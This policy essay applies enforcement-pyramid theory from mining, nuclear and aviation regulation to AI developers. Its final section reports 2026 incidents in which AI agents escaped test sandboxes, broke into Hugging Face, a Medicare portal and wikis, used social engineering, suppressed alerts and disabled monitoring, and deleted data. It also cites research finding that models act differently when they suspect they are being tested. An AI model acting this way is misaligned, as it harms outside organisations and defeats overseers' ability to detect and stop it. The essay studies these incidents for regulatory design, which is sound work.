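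The pyramid is supposed to avoid the trap by having the regulator try persuasion first, but a firm that considers the rule unjustified may resent a fine however many warnings came before it. This could easily happen with AI, where a developer may sincerely believe a required test is useless or the danger is imaginary. Starting with persuasion gives the regulator time to explain the rule, and sometimes to discover that the developer is right, but the two may still disagree.

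*Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) makes a more general version of this argument. It hypothesizes that tit-for-tat is more likely to work when the law matches the morality of the people it regulates, meaning that they support what the law requires, accept the legislator's authority, and share the law's idea of guilt. For example, a manager who believes that only deliberate wrongdoing deserves punishment will resent a fine for an honest mistake. To build agreement on these points, a regulator needs close knowledge of the industry and more competent inspectors. The article bases its hypothesis on a combination of earlier theories and ethnographic studies of compliance, but does not test it statistically.

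### Putting escalation into practice

The theory also assumes that inspectors can choose the right response and that firms will understand it. In *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, Mascini and Van Wijk (2009) checked both assumptions by observing and interviewing inspectors and conducting a survey. Inspectors treated comparable cases differently, and obstacles kept them from using the style that best suited a case. Firms also tended to find inspectors more coercive than the inspectors meant to be.

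An inspector may think she is still giving friendly advice when the firm believes she has already turned tough. If the firm responds tit-for-tat by cooperating less, the inspector sees a reason to escalate, and each side thinks the other started it. An AI regulator could make enforcement more consistent by having one small team deal with every developer, but it would still need to tell developers plainly whether it was offering advice or giving a formal warning.

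A regulator may also have a full set of penalties and not use them as a pyramid. Welsh (2009), in *Civil Penalties and Responsive Regulation*, examined how the Australian Securities and Investments Commission used the civil penalties in Australia's company law. In theory these penalties fit neatly into an enforcement pyramid, but Welsh found that the commission's use of them differed from the theory. Lawmakers who write graded penalties into an AI law therefore can't assume that the regulator will escalate through them.

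Despite such difficulties, the pyramid has been influential. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that practitioners like it because it justifies the professional discretion they already want, and that scholars like it because it offers a practical way to improve regulation without political arguments about how far to regulate business. If he is right, its popularity is poor evidence that escalation works. He also complains that researchers have reduced responsive regulation to the pyramid and neglected those political questions. For AI, one such question is who decides how much risk the public should bear, which regulators cannot settle by designing a schedule of penalties.

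### Few firms and rare disasters

Most of this evidence comes from regulators that oversee many firms. The Reserve Bank and the oil regulators are closer to an AI regulator because they oversaw fewer, larger firms, but the survey that covered them did not measure effectiveness. A policy covering 100,000 plants can be a great success even if several hundred never respond. If one of five AI developers doesn't respond, that is a fifth of the industry, and that developer may have the most dangerous model.

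The American regulators also had regular opportunities to find violations and respond. On average, they inspected a compliant plant about once every three years and a high priority violator about once every eight months. Blundell and colleagues assume that violations happen by chance and that the plant and the regulator learn of them at the same time. In their model, a violator decides only whether to fix the problem. This is reasonable for a faulty valve, but it leaves out a firm that breaks a rule on purpose and hides it. Their result is therefore good evidence that escalation gets firms to correct known breaches, but little evidence about whether it deters concealed ones. An AI regulator could apply the result with some confidence to a late report that it already knows about.

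Regulators could also respond to these harms while they were still accumulating. The average electricity plant in the high priority group caused about $97 million of pollution damage a quarter, but a regulator that waited one quarter too long could still prevent the next quarter's damage. Blundell and colleagues calculated damage from average emissions in each group, so their method couldn't detect a change in the risk of a rare disaster. They also left out hazardous pollutants, for which the data were poorer, so the benzene from the Texas refinery would not have counted.

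Even a large set of records may contain no information about a rare enough catastrophe. The plants in the study spent about 103,000 quarters out of compliance. If each of those quarters had carried a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe, there would still have been a 90 percent chance of none, in which case the records would look the same as if there had been no risk.

Studies of AI developers will have far fewer observations. Watching five developers for ten years provides only 50 developer-years. Even if each developer had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, which would be alarmingly high, there would be about a 60 percent chance of a decade without one. A regulator might then credit its policy of persuasion for a result that was due to luck.

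## How regulators of dangerous industries change the pyramid

Regulators of coal mines, nuclear reactors and aircraft look for known hazards and early signs of trouble, because they can't wait for enough disasters to find out which enforcement policy works best. They persuade firms most of the time, as the enforcement pyramid recommends, but they can also use stronger powers before milder measures have failed.

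### Coal mines

Braithwaite developed the pyramid while studying coal mining, an industry with a long history of mass deaths. *To Punish or Persuade* (1985) examines 39 mine disasters, 19 of them in the United States. Braithwaite found that violations of safety rules had caused the deaths in 25 of the 39, according to *War Games* (Elias, 1984), a review of the book. Many of the disasters closely resembled earlier ones. In 1966 a heap of mine waste slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan, in an area where such slides were common, and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Braithwaite concluded that mine disasters are "patterned, predictable events" and therefore preventable.

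This is good evidence that inspectors should look for violations, but it doesn't show how often a violation leads to a disaster, because Braithwaite started from the disasters rather than from all the mines that had broken the same rules. A regulator would also need to know how often that happens to decide how long to persuade a firm.

Braithwaite's evidence on whether punishment reduces mining deaths was mixed. Deaths in American coal mines fell from 3,241 in 1907 to 70 in 1983, and British deaths also fell sharply. But Britain punished mine operators less after it nationalised the industry, while the United States punished them more. Braithwaite therefore considered other explanations, such as strong unions and the takeover of small mines by large companies with more uniform standards. In 1981, 70 percent of American mining deaths occurred in non-union mines, although that figure is hard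 to interpret without knowing what share of miners worked in them. The five American companies with the best safety records trained their workers well, set clear lines of accountability and made inspectors answerable to people other than company managers. An AI developer could similarly have its safety testers report to the board instead of the executive in charge of the product.

Braithwaite judged that punishment and persuasion probably both work, but inspection may matter more than the size of the fine. *Underground Coal Mining Accidents and Government Enforcement of Safety Regulations* (1977) found that the stronger inspectorate Congress created in 1969 reduced deaths and injuries, while fines had a negligible effect. Braithwaite also found that the most productive mines had the fewest accidents, which would give companies their own reason to be careful. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation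 in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) offers less support for this, since it reports that productivity and accident rates in American underground coal mines have both fallen since 2000.

British workplace safety law relies on employers to regulate themselves under pressure from unions and inspectors. *A Deadly Consensus* (Tombs and Whyte, 2010) reports that formal enforcement virtually collapsed over a 12-year period, mostly under a Labour government that favoured partnership with business, as the regulator came under political pressure and ran short of resources. Tombs and Whyte blame theories like Braithwaite's for making this easy, because they treat most firms as willing to comply. Braithwaite could fairly reply that a regulator who never escalates isn't following his advice. But persuasion is cheaper than prosecution, so a government that wants to save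 money can adopt the base of the pyramid and neglect the rest.

The American mining law of 1977 makes escalation less dependent on the regulator's discretion. Under its ordinary steps, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining*, an inspector who finds a violation issues a written citation and sets a reasonable time to fix it. If the operator misses the deadline and has no good reason for an extension, the inspector orders everyone out of the affected area except the people needed to fix the problem. If an operator inexcusably commits a serious violation and then another violation within 90 days, the inspector clears the area without first allowing time to fix the second one. Similar violations bring further orders until an inspection finds none. A miner also has the right to request an immediate inspection, and the law keeps the miner's name from the operator.

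The law calls for even stricter treatment of a mine with a pattern of serious violations. After a written notice, any serious violation found within 90 days leads to a withdrawal order, and the mine leaves this status only when an inspection of the whole site finds no serious violations. But the law left the Mine Safety and Health Administration to decide what counts as a pattern. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, reports that the agency did not use this power until April 2011, more than 30 years after Congress created it.

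Inspectors bypass all these steps when they find an imminent danger, which the law defines as a condition or practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before anyone can correct it. They must order people out of the area at once, even if the operator has broken no rule and has a perfect record. Under the U.S. Code, the operator has 30 days to challenge the order before an independent commission, but neither the commission nor a court can suspend it in the meantime, as they can an ordinary withdrawal order.

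An order to clear a dangerous area of a mine doesn't punish the operator, so the inspector can issue it without establishing fault. The inspector can still issue a citation for any violation, and the agency can still propose a fine. The order covers only the dangerous area, so the rest of the mine can keep working. This makes it easier to use than the power to close a whole company. Clearing the area protects people because the danger is confined to it, which is true of few AI hazards.

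A less familiar part of the same law may be closer to the problem with AI. It applies when a danger is not yet imminent, existing technology can't remove it, and nobody can give reasonable assurance that continued mining won't make it imminent. The inspector issues a notice, and the agency investigates and holds a public hearing if anyone affected asks for one. It can then keep people out until the danger is gone. An AI regulator with this power could stop a developer from continuing with a model that nobody knew how to make safe, without proving that a disaster was imminent. A hearing would let the developer object, but it would also take time.

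### Nuclear reactors

A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a reactor in the United States. Under the traditional procedure, it first gets a permit to build and later a licence to operate. It has to analyse a set of possible accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe, and show that the plant's safety systems would cope. The licence includes limits on how the plant may run. If the plant exceeds one, the operator must shut the reactor down or take a remedial step that the licence allows. The NRC and the operator therefore settle in advance many decisions about stopping that they would otherwise have to make under pressure.

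Since 2000, the NRC has used the Action Matrix to decide how closely to supervise each operating reactor. Operators report performance indicators every quarter, such as how often the reactor has shut down unexpectedly, and inspectors add their own findings. The NRC colours each result green, white, yellow or red, from least to most serious. For most findings about reactor safety, the colour depends on how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core. An increase below one in a million is green, and one above one in 10,000 is red.

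| Results for the plant | Main response |
|---|---|
| All green | Routine inspections, and the operator corrects problems itself |
| One or two white | An extra inspection of what caused the problem |
| One yellow, or several white in related areas | A wider inspection and a meeting with senior NRC staff |
| One red, or several yellow | An inspection of the whole plant, usually with formal commitments or orders |
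| Unacceptable performance | The operator may not run the reactor |

The matrix resembles an enforcement pyramid, but a single red finding moves a plant straight from the top row of the table to the fourth. Because the response depends on the danger rather than the managers' attitude, the matrix largely avoids Yeung's objection that responsive regulation can let a cooperative firm off lightly for a grave breach. Escalation also mostly means more scrutiny. The NRC decides on fines separately, so it can find out more about a plant without first proving that the operator deserves punishment.

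Rating findings by colour requires a credible estimate of risk. Engineers can produce one for a reactor by modelling its pumps, valves and pipes and using decades of records on how often each kind of part fails. *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) warns that it is hard for regulators to derive reliable probabilities from rare events, and that a numerical score can hide doubts about the judgment behind it. An AI regulator could rate its findings red or green now, but the colours would mostly reflect expert opinion.

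Even with good engineering models, the NRC missed a serious danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2001, inspections at other American reactors found cracks in nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. A badly cracked nozzle could shoot out and let cooling water escape. The NRC staff planned to order Davis-Besse to stop generating power by 31 December 2001 and to prove that its nozzles had no significant defects before restarting. The draft, *Order Modifying License* (2001), was marked "effective immediately".

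FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, wanted to keep it running until a maintenance shutdown planned for the new year. It argued that stopping early could be expensive and cause power shortages in Ohio, as CBS News reported in *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*. It also sent the NRC a revised risk assessment and promised to shut down on 16 February 2002 and inspect the nozzles then. It promised to run the reactor at a lower temperature until that date to slow any cracking, and to keep as many backup safety systems available as possible. The staff dropped the order, and William Travers, the NRC's executive director, told the commissioners in *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01* that the staff now had enough information to justify the delay.

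This was close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. The regulator had a severe sanction ready, the firm responded with an offer, and they settled on a cooperative solution. But on 5 March 2002, with the reactor shut down, workers found that corrosion had made a football-sized hole in its lid, as Nuclear Engineering International describes. Acid in leaking cooling water had gone through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the pressure. There was no accident, but GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by congressional auditors, called the corrosion the industry's most serious safety issue since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

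People inside the agency disagreed about whether the delay had been reasonable. According to ENR, a construction industry magazine, the agency's inspector general reported that staff had allowed it largely because of the cost to FirstEnergy. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), called the delay "slight" and accepted only part of one of the inspector general's five findings. Long, who took part in the decision, recalls that managers opposed the order and the technical reviewers supported it. Everyone agreed that the plant was unlikely to eject a nozzle before 16 February, but Long rightly did not accept that this meant there was no significant safety concern.

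The NRC later estimated that the damage had added about 6 in 1,000 to the chance of core damage during the plant's last year of operation. If the risk was the same every day, the 47 days of delay added about 0.8 in 1,000. If shutting down on time would have cost $40 million, the break-even rule justifies the delay only if core damage would have cost less than about $52 billion. A meltdown contained inside the building might cost less than that, but one that spread radiation across Ohio could cost more. The hole was probably growing, which would make the risk in the final weeks higher than the average and the break-even figure lower.

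The backup systems the NRC relied on may have been weaker than it thought. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, notes that screens in the emergency cooling system later turned out to be grossly undersized. Debris could have clogged them after a pipe break.

The NRC failed for years to recognise that corrosion was eating away the lid, while the disputed delay lasted less than seven weeks. Its inspectors had noticed signs of leakage and corrosion but had not understood their importance. The agency considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) reported the view that the NRC would have closed the plant immediately if it had known about the hole. In 2006, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that it had knowingly given the agency false information while arguing for the delay, and agreed to pay $28 million.

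A regulator that rewards a good record with lighter inspection therefore needs to check that the record is true, which tit-for-tat assumes. At Davis-Besse, the firm's apparent cooperation made the regulator less likely to find out whether its record was true. The NRC later used its strongest power and kept the plant shut until March 2004. The closure cost FirstEnergy hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than the $5.45 million fine the agency proposed in 2005.

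Reactor operators also police one another. After Three Mile Island they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, visit and grade plants. INPO discusses the grades privately with the companies' chief executives. Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* that the operators accept this because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. A chief executive whose plant gets a poor grade therefore has to face colleagues whose businesses he is putting at risk. Rees calls this "communitarian regulation" and considers it remarkably effective. He also thinks that INPO's influence depends on the NRC, which can act against a company that ignores its peers.

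AI developers have a similar reason to watch one another, since a disaster involving one company's model could bring strict laws for the whole industry. But when INPO began, most American utilities sold electricity in separate territories and rarely competed for customers, so they could share safety information without helping a rival. AI developers compete directly, and one might gain customers from a rival's smaller failures even if it would suffer from a large one. INPO also didn't prevent the damage at Davis-Besse, so peer visits can't replace independent inspection.

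### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new airliner's design before US airlines can carry passengers in it. The manufacturer analyses what could go wrong and tests the parts and the whole aircraft. It must show that no single fault can cause a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft, and that each such failure has a chance of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA lets approved employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking on its behalf because it doesn't have enough specialists to do it all.

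After certification, the FAA relies heavily on people reporting their own mistakes. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident can send a report within 10 days to a system that NASA runs. NASA removes the names before it shares the information. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it can still put the violation on record, but it doesn't fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This protection excludes deliberate violations, crimes and accidents, as well as pilots with a recent violation on record. An airline can also avoid a fine by reporting its own breach before the FAA discovers it, stopping the breach at once and agreeing to a permanent fix that the FAA can check.

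The FAA's leniency is more limited than Ayres and Braithwaite's. It waives a small penalty for an error that has harmed nobody, and in exchange it learns about a hazard that other pilots may also encounter. Pilots also have less reason to fear reporting an error to NASA than to the FAA, which can take away their licences.

When an aircraft seems too dangerous to fly, the FAA can ground every aircraft of that type. It doesn't have to fine the manufacturer first or show that anyone broke a rule. But this power only prevents crashes if the FAA uses it in time, and the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after two fatal crashes.

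Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier versions, which changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail's horizontal surface to about four times the original design. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within seconds, so it did not classify the failure as catastrophic, a classification that would have ruled out relying on a single sensor.

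The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 without fully understanding changes to MCAS, part of its flight-control software. Boeing had not given the agency a complete, updated assessment of the software, and the agency had delegated much of the review to Boeing's own employees. The FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about how the software worked. Certification takes place before an aircraft enters service, but it didn't prevent the danger here because the FAA had assessed a safer system than the one Boeing built.

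On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew switched off the electric motor that moved the tail surface and landed safely. They reported some of the warnings they had seen, but left out important details, including how they had regained control. The airline put the aircraft back into service, and the next morning it crashed and killed all 189 people on board. The crew had reported a precursor, but nobody who handled the report knew enough about MCAS to recognise it, and a promise not to punish people for reporting can't fix that lack of knowledge.

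The FAA then told pilots how to respond to the malfunction and let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could have as many as 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime of about 45 years. On 10 March 2019, MCAS contributed to a second crash, in Ethiopia, which killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, many other countries followed, and the FAA grounded it on 13 March. The FAA did not allow flights to resume until November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software and the FAA had set new training requirements for pilots.

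The grounding took effect quickly because airlines knew where every aircraft was and could stop flying it. But the FAA had a serious warning and an official estimate of further deaths more than three months before the second crash. It had the power to ground the aircraft immediately but was unwilling to do so while the manufacturer was cooperating on a fix.

### What an AI regulator could copy

Companies in all three industries need official approval before they start dangerous activities. Underground coal operators, for instance, must get their ventilation and roof-support plans approved. Regulators then use persuasion for many of the problems discovered before anyone is hurt, and can order an immediate stop when danger is imminent. If regulators treated AI developers the same way, they would keep most of the pyramid for duties that apply before harm occurs.

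Approval is harder for AI because the ways a model can fail are less well known. Researchers can name some, such as helping a user make a pathogen or breaking into computer systems. But they can't list a model's parts and calculate how often each will fail, as engineers can for a reactor. A test may prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but not finding one doesn't prove it is absent. The testers may have used the wrong instructions, or a user may later connect the model to a tool that makes it more capable.

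A regulator could still require approval even without a figure like one in a billion. It could ask the developer to show that skilled outsiders had tried to defeat the safeguards and failed, and limit a new model to a small group of users at first. The approval would have to lapse if the developer made an important change. A developer could easily repeat Boeing's mistake with MCAS if it tested a model as a chatbot and later allowed it to operate computers.

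AI developers can count precursors to a catastrophe, such as attempts at serious misuse, cases in which testers defeat a safeguard, and times when a model acts outside the limits its operators set. But these counts are hard to interpret. Reported attempts may double because the danger has grown, because twice as many people use the model, or because the company has become better at spotting them. For many plant faults, the NRC can estimate the change in the chance of core damage. AI regulators have no tested way to estimate how a safeguard failure changes the chance of a catastrophe, so they couldn't safely let a good set of indicators replace inspections.

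Lenient treatment of reported errors should transfer more easily. A developer that accidentally discovers a safeguard failure and promptly reports it could avoid a fine if it fixes the problem and lets the regulator check. As in aviation, a developer that deliberately conceals a failure should lose that protection. But NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among many thousands of others, while a report about a frontier model would often identify its developer even without a name. Confidentiality might therefore be more useful to individual employees, who could report to a body separate from both the company and the regulator.

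A regulator can stop an imminent danger only if it can recognise the danger before the harm is done. A mine inspector can measure explosive gas, but an AI regulator may have only a disputed test result. If the law made the AI regulator wait until experts agreed that disaster was close, it would probably act too late. The mining rule for dangers with no known remedy is a better starting point, because the regulator needs to show only that nobody can give reasonable assurance of safety.

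A regulator could shut down a model the way it grounds an aircraft only if the model runs solely on computers its developer controls. Even then, a shutdown could disrupt many businesses that depend on the model, and the regulator might hesitate, as the NRC did over power supplies in Ohio. It would be more likely to act early if it could also order a narrower stop, such as disabling one ability or suspending one group of users, as a mine inspector clears one area.

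Reactor licences suggest a way to reduce that hesitation. Before release, a developer and its regulator could agree on conditions that would automatically pause a model, such as a failure of the system that monitors for dangerous misuse, or evidence that someone has copied the weights without permission. They could tell whether the monitoring was working without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. The developer could argue for restarting the model, but it would stay off until the dispute was resolved.

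## What the record of AI developers shows about contact, detection and harm

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. An agent is an AI model that does a task by itself, for instance by writing programs and using websites. Neither company meant its agents to attack outsiders, and most of the known incidents happened while the companies were training or testing models. The damage was small compared with a mine disaster, but the incidents are the first real evidence on whether a regulator would meet these developers often and learn of their lapses in time, and whether the harm would be recoverable.

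### Evaluators and enforcers

Five American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) train most of the models at or near the frontier, and a few Chinese developers are close behind. They release models often enough to give a regulator frequent contact with them. OpenAI made major releases on 9 July and 3 September 2026, 56 days apart. If all five American companies kept up that pace, a regulator would see about 33 releases a year, or one every 11 days. One interval at one company is weak evidence, but even at half that pace, a regulator would deal with each developer more often than inspectors visit most nursing homes.

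So far, the public bodies that see new models earliest are evaluators, which test models but can't punish anyone. In August 2026, one of them, Britain's AI Security Institute, recorded 19 actions in which models used social engineering (manipulating people) to get results (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol two. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also depends on voluntary agreements with developers.

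AI developers now deal with several enforcers that can punish them. The longest relationship is probably OpenAI's with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. It began gently, with Bonta saying he was "encouraged" after talking to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about children who use the company's chatbot, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). In October 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena, and on 16 November it sued the company.

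The sequence of talks, subpoena and lawsuit resembles the escalation in the enforcement pyramid, but the friendly talks were about a different harm, so they were not really a first attempt to persuade OpenAI to control its agents. The escalation was also slow by the industry's standards. Bonta sued 118 days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, about twice the gap between the company's two summer releases.

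The European Union's AI Office moved at a similar speed. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The European Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was planning formal proceedings for December or January. Officially, it was still reading the replies.

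Legislators have also been asking questions. Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). He can embarrass the company or propose a new law, but he can't enforce existing laws.

So the assumption of repeated contact holds fairly well, at least for OpenAI. But tit-for-tat requires a player who can both see the other side's move and respond to it, and here different bodies do these two things. An evaluator may notice a dangerous tendency before release but have no power to act on it, while an enforcer with that power may learn of the problem from the news. Governments could tell evaluators to pass on everything they find, but developers that give evaluators access voluntarily might then give them less.

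Contact with an enforcer doesn't guarantee information either. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and dealt constructively with Attorney General Rob Bonta's office.

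The complaint also says that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is now using that disclosure against OpenAI in court. Another developer might conclude that it is safer to search less hard for such failures, or to say less about what it finds. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by being lenient with people who report their own mistakes. Bonta could fairly answer that he is also suing over what OpenAI concealed, and that aviation's leniency doesn't cover concealment.

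### How long the incidents went unnoticed

The Hugging Face attack began as a test of how well several OpenAI models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the models with reduced safeguards in an environment that was supposed to cut them off from the internet, but they got out. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and were inside its systems from 11 to 13 July.

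Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its network only on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. It discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

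The public admission came quickly, ten days after the attack began, but OpenAI later concluded that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier, in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. This longer delay matters more for a regulator hoping to prevent harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

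The Australian government waited much longer to hear about a breach of one of its own systems. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching through billions of training and test runs. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, in an email to an inbox where the public can report security flaws.

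OpenAI's email telling the Australian government about the breach arrived 83 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and then at least another 29 to report it. The agency that runs Medicare noticed the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. A duty to report would have shortened the 29 days but not the first 54, because OpenAI didn't yet know about the breach.

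Both of OpenAI's summer releases fell within the 83-day lag. A regulator with the power to block releases would have had to decide on the July one before either OpenAI or the government knew of the breach, and on the September one when OpenAI knew but the government did not. The lag therefore matters for decisions about releases, though it hardly matters by Scholz's reckoning, in which a round might last a year.

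| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic announced it on 30 July |
| Agents on Wikimedia's sites | Partly in May | Unclear | Wikimedia announced it on 5 October |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September |
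| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–21 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July and OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July |
| OpenAI agent reaching an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes | By 25 September |

The April date for Anthropic's incidents comes from an Anadolu Agency report in July. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

No regulator appears to have discovered any of these incidents first. Hugging Face found the break-in on its own systems. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, searched its sites after hearing about other cases and found activity by agents it believes OpenAI ran (Bot Mutiny, *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis*, 2026). Reuters revealed that agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, which OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, 2026). OpenAI's chief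 strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

Detection within OpenAI seems to be getting faster, from weeks in June to days in July and minutes in September, but the dates would look much the same if it weren't. Incidents that a company is slow to notice also come to light later, so any recent ones may still be unknown. If an agent had broken into another government website on 20 September and the news had taken as long as it did in the Medicare case, the Australian government would not have heard about it until 12 December.

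Nobody knows how many incidents are still hidden. When California sued, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control, about a third of the number it had admitted to the state, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Information Age reports that OpenAI is still spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search some 50 petabytes of records, and that it has notified over 100 organisations. Anthropic told the same Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving the country's government websites, but how reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly it searched. Similarly, a developer's absence from the table doesn't prove that its agents behaved better.

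### What tests and monitoring miss

Regulators could test models before release to try to catch problems sooner, but a test is informative only if the model behaves the same way outside it, and there is evidence that some models don't. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research, gave models opportunities to break rules covertly. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert rule-breaking fell when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen that idea and rose when they removed it.

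A good test result may therefore make a model look safer than it is. The size of the error is hard to estimate, because that would require knowing how the model behaves when it detects no sign of a test and nobody is measuring. Reactor regulators don't have this problem, since a valve works the same way whether or not it is being inspected.

Anthropic's incidents show that what is meant to be a test can also turn out to be real. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, set up an exercise incorrectly, so models that should have been working in a simulated environment had access to the real internet. One model reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target. A test like this creates a danger before release, when a law that applies only to released products would not cover it.

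Monitoring a model while it works avoids some of the weaknesses of tests but has weaknesses of its own. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, its researchers found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta cites both disclosures in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

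On the other hand, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on the company's public products would have recognised the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had the means to detect the attack but wasn't using them on models it was running with fewer restraints. An upstream duty could help here. A regulator could require developers to monitor internal research at least as closely as public products, and an inspector could check that the monitoring was on without having to predict what a model would do.

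Detection also has to lead to action. In the 20 September incident, an agent in a training run got out of its isolated environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes but had no automatic way to stop the run, so it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, about 150 an hour. No regulator can respond at that speed, so the first response has to come from the developer's own systems, and the regulator's job is to make sure beforehand that those systems work.

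Outside reviewers could also check the developer's account afterwards. At OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face incident. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, so the reviewers could explain how the agents had worked together that week but not why nobody had acted on the warning signs since May.

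### The damage and the law

Hugging Face reported that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the kind of test the models were taking. It found no effect on other models or datasets that its customers use. Hugging Face's security team still spent two weeks dealing with the consequences, according to California's complaint. The agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI has since been rebuilding its test environments to isolate them better.

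In the Medicare portal, the agent read some internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that agents also retrieved configuration details and survey totals from a Victorian health reporting system. The Medicare agency began to fix the weakness once its staff had read the email. The agents' traffic may also have contributed to a partial Wikimedia outage in May, the most serious of their possible effects there. Almost all of the edits Wikimedia found were tests on pages that ordinary readers wouldn't see.

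Anthropic's agents did more direct damage to individuals' data. One model read a user's personal information after trying and failing to abort the task. Another downloaded user data and deleted records. A third broke into unrelated accounts before stopping, and Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems installed. The owners can remove the software, and a business with backups can restore its records. Nobody can undo the reading of private information, but that loss is small, so the harms so far have been survivable even though not all were reversible.

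These incidents did not necessarily break the law. California is suing OpenAI for unfair business practices and public nuisance, under laws that are not specific to AI, and wants a court to order changes. No court has ruled on the claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Australia is still considering whether the Medicare breach was illegal.

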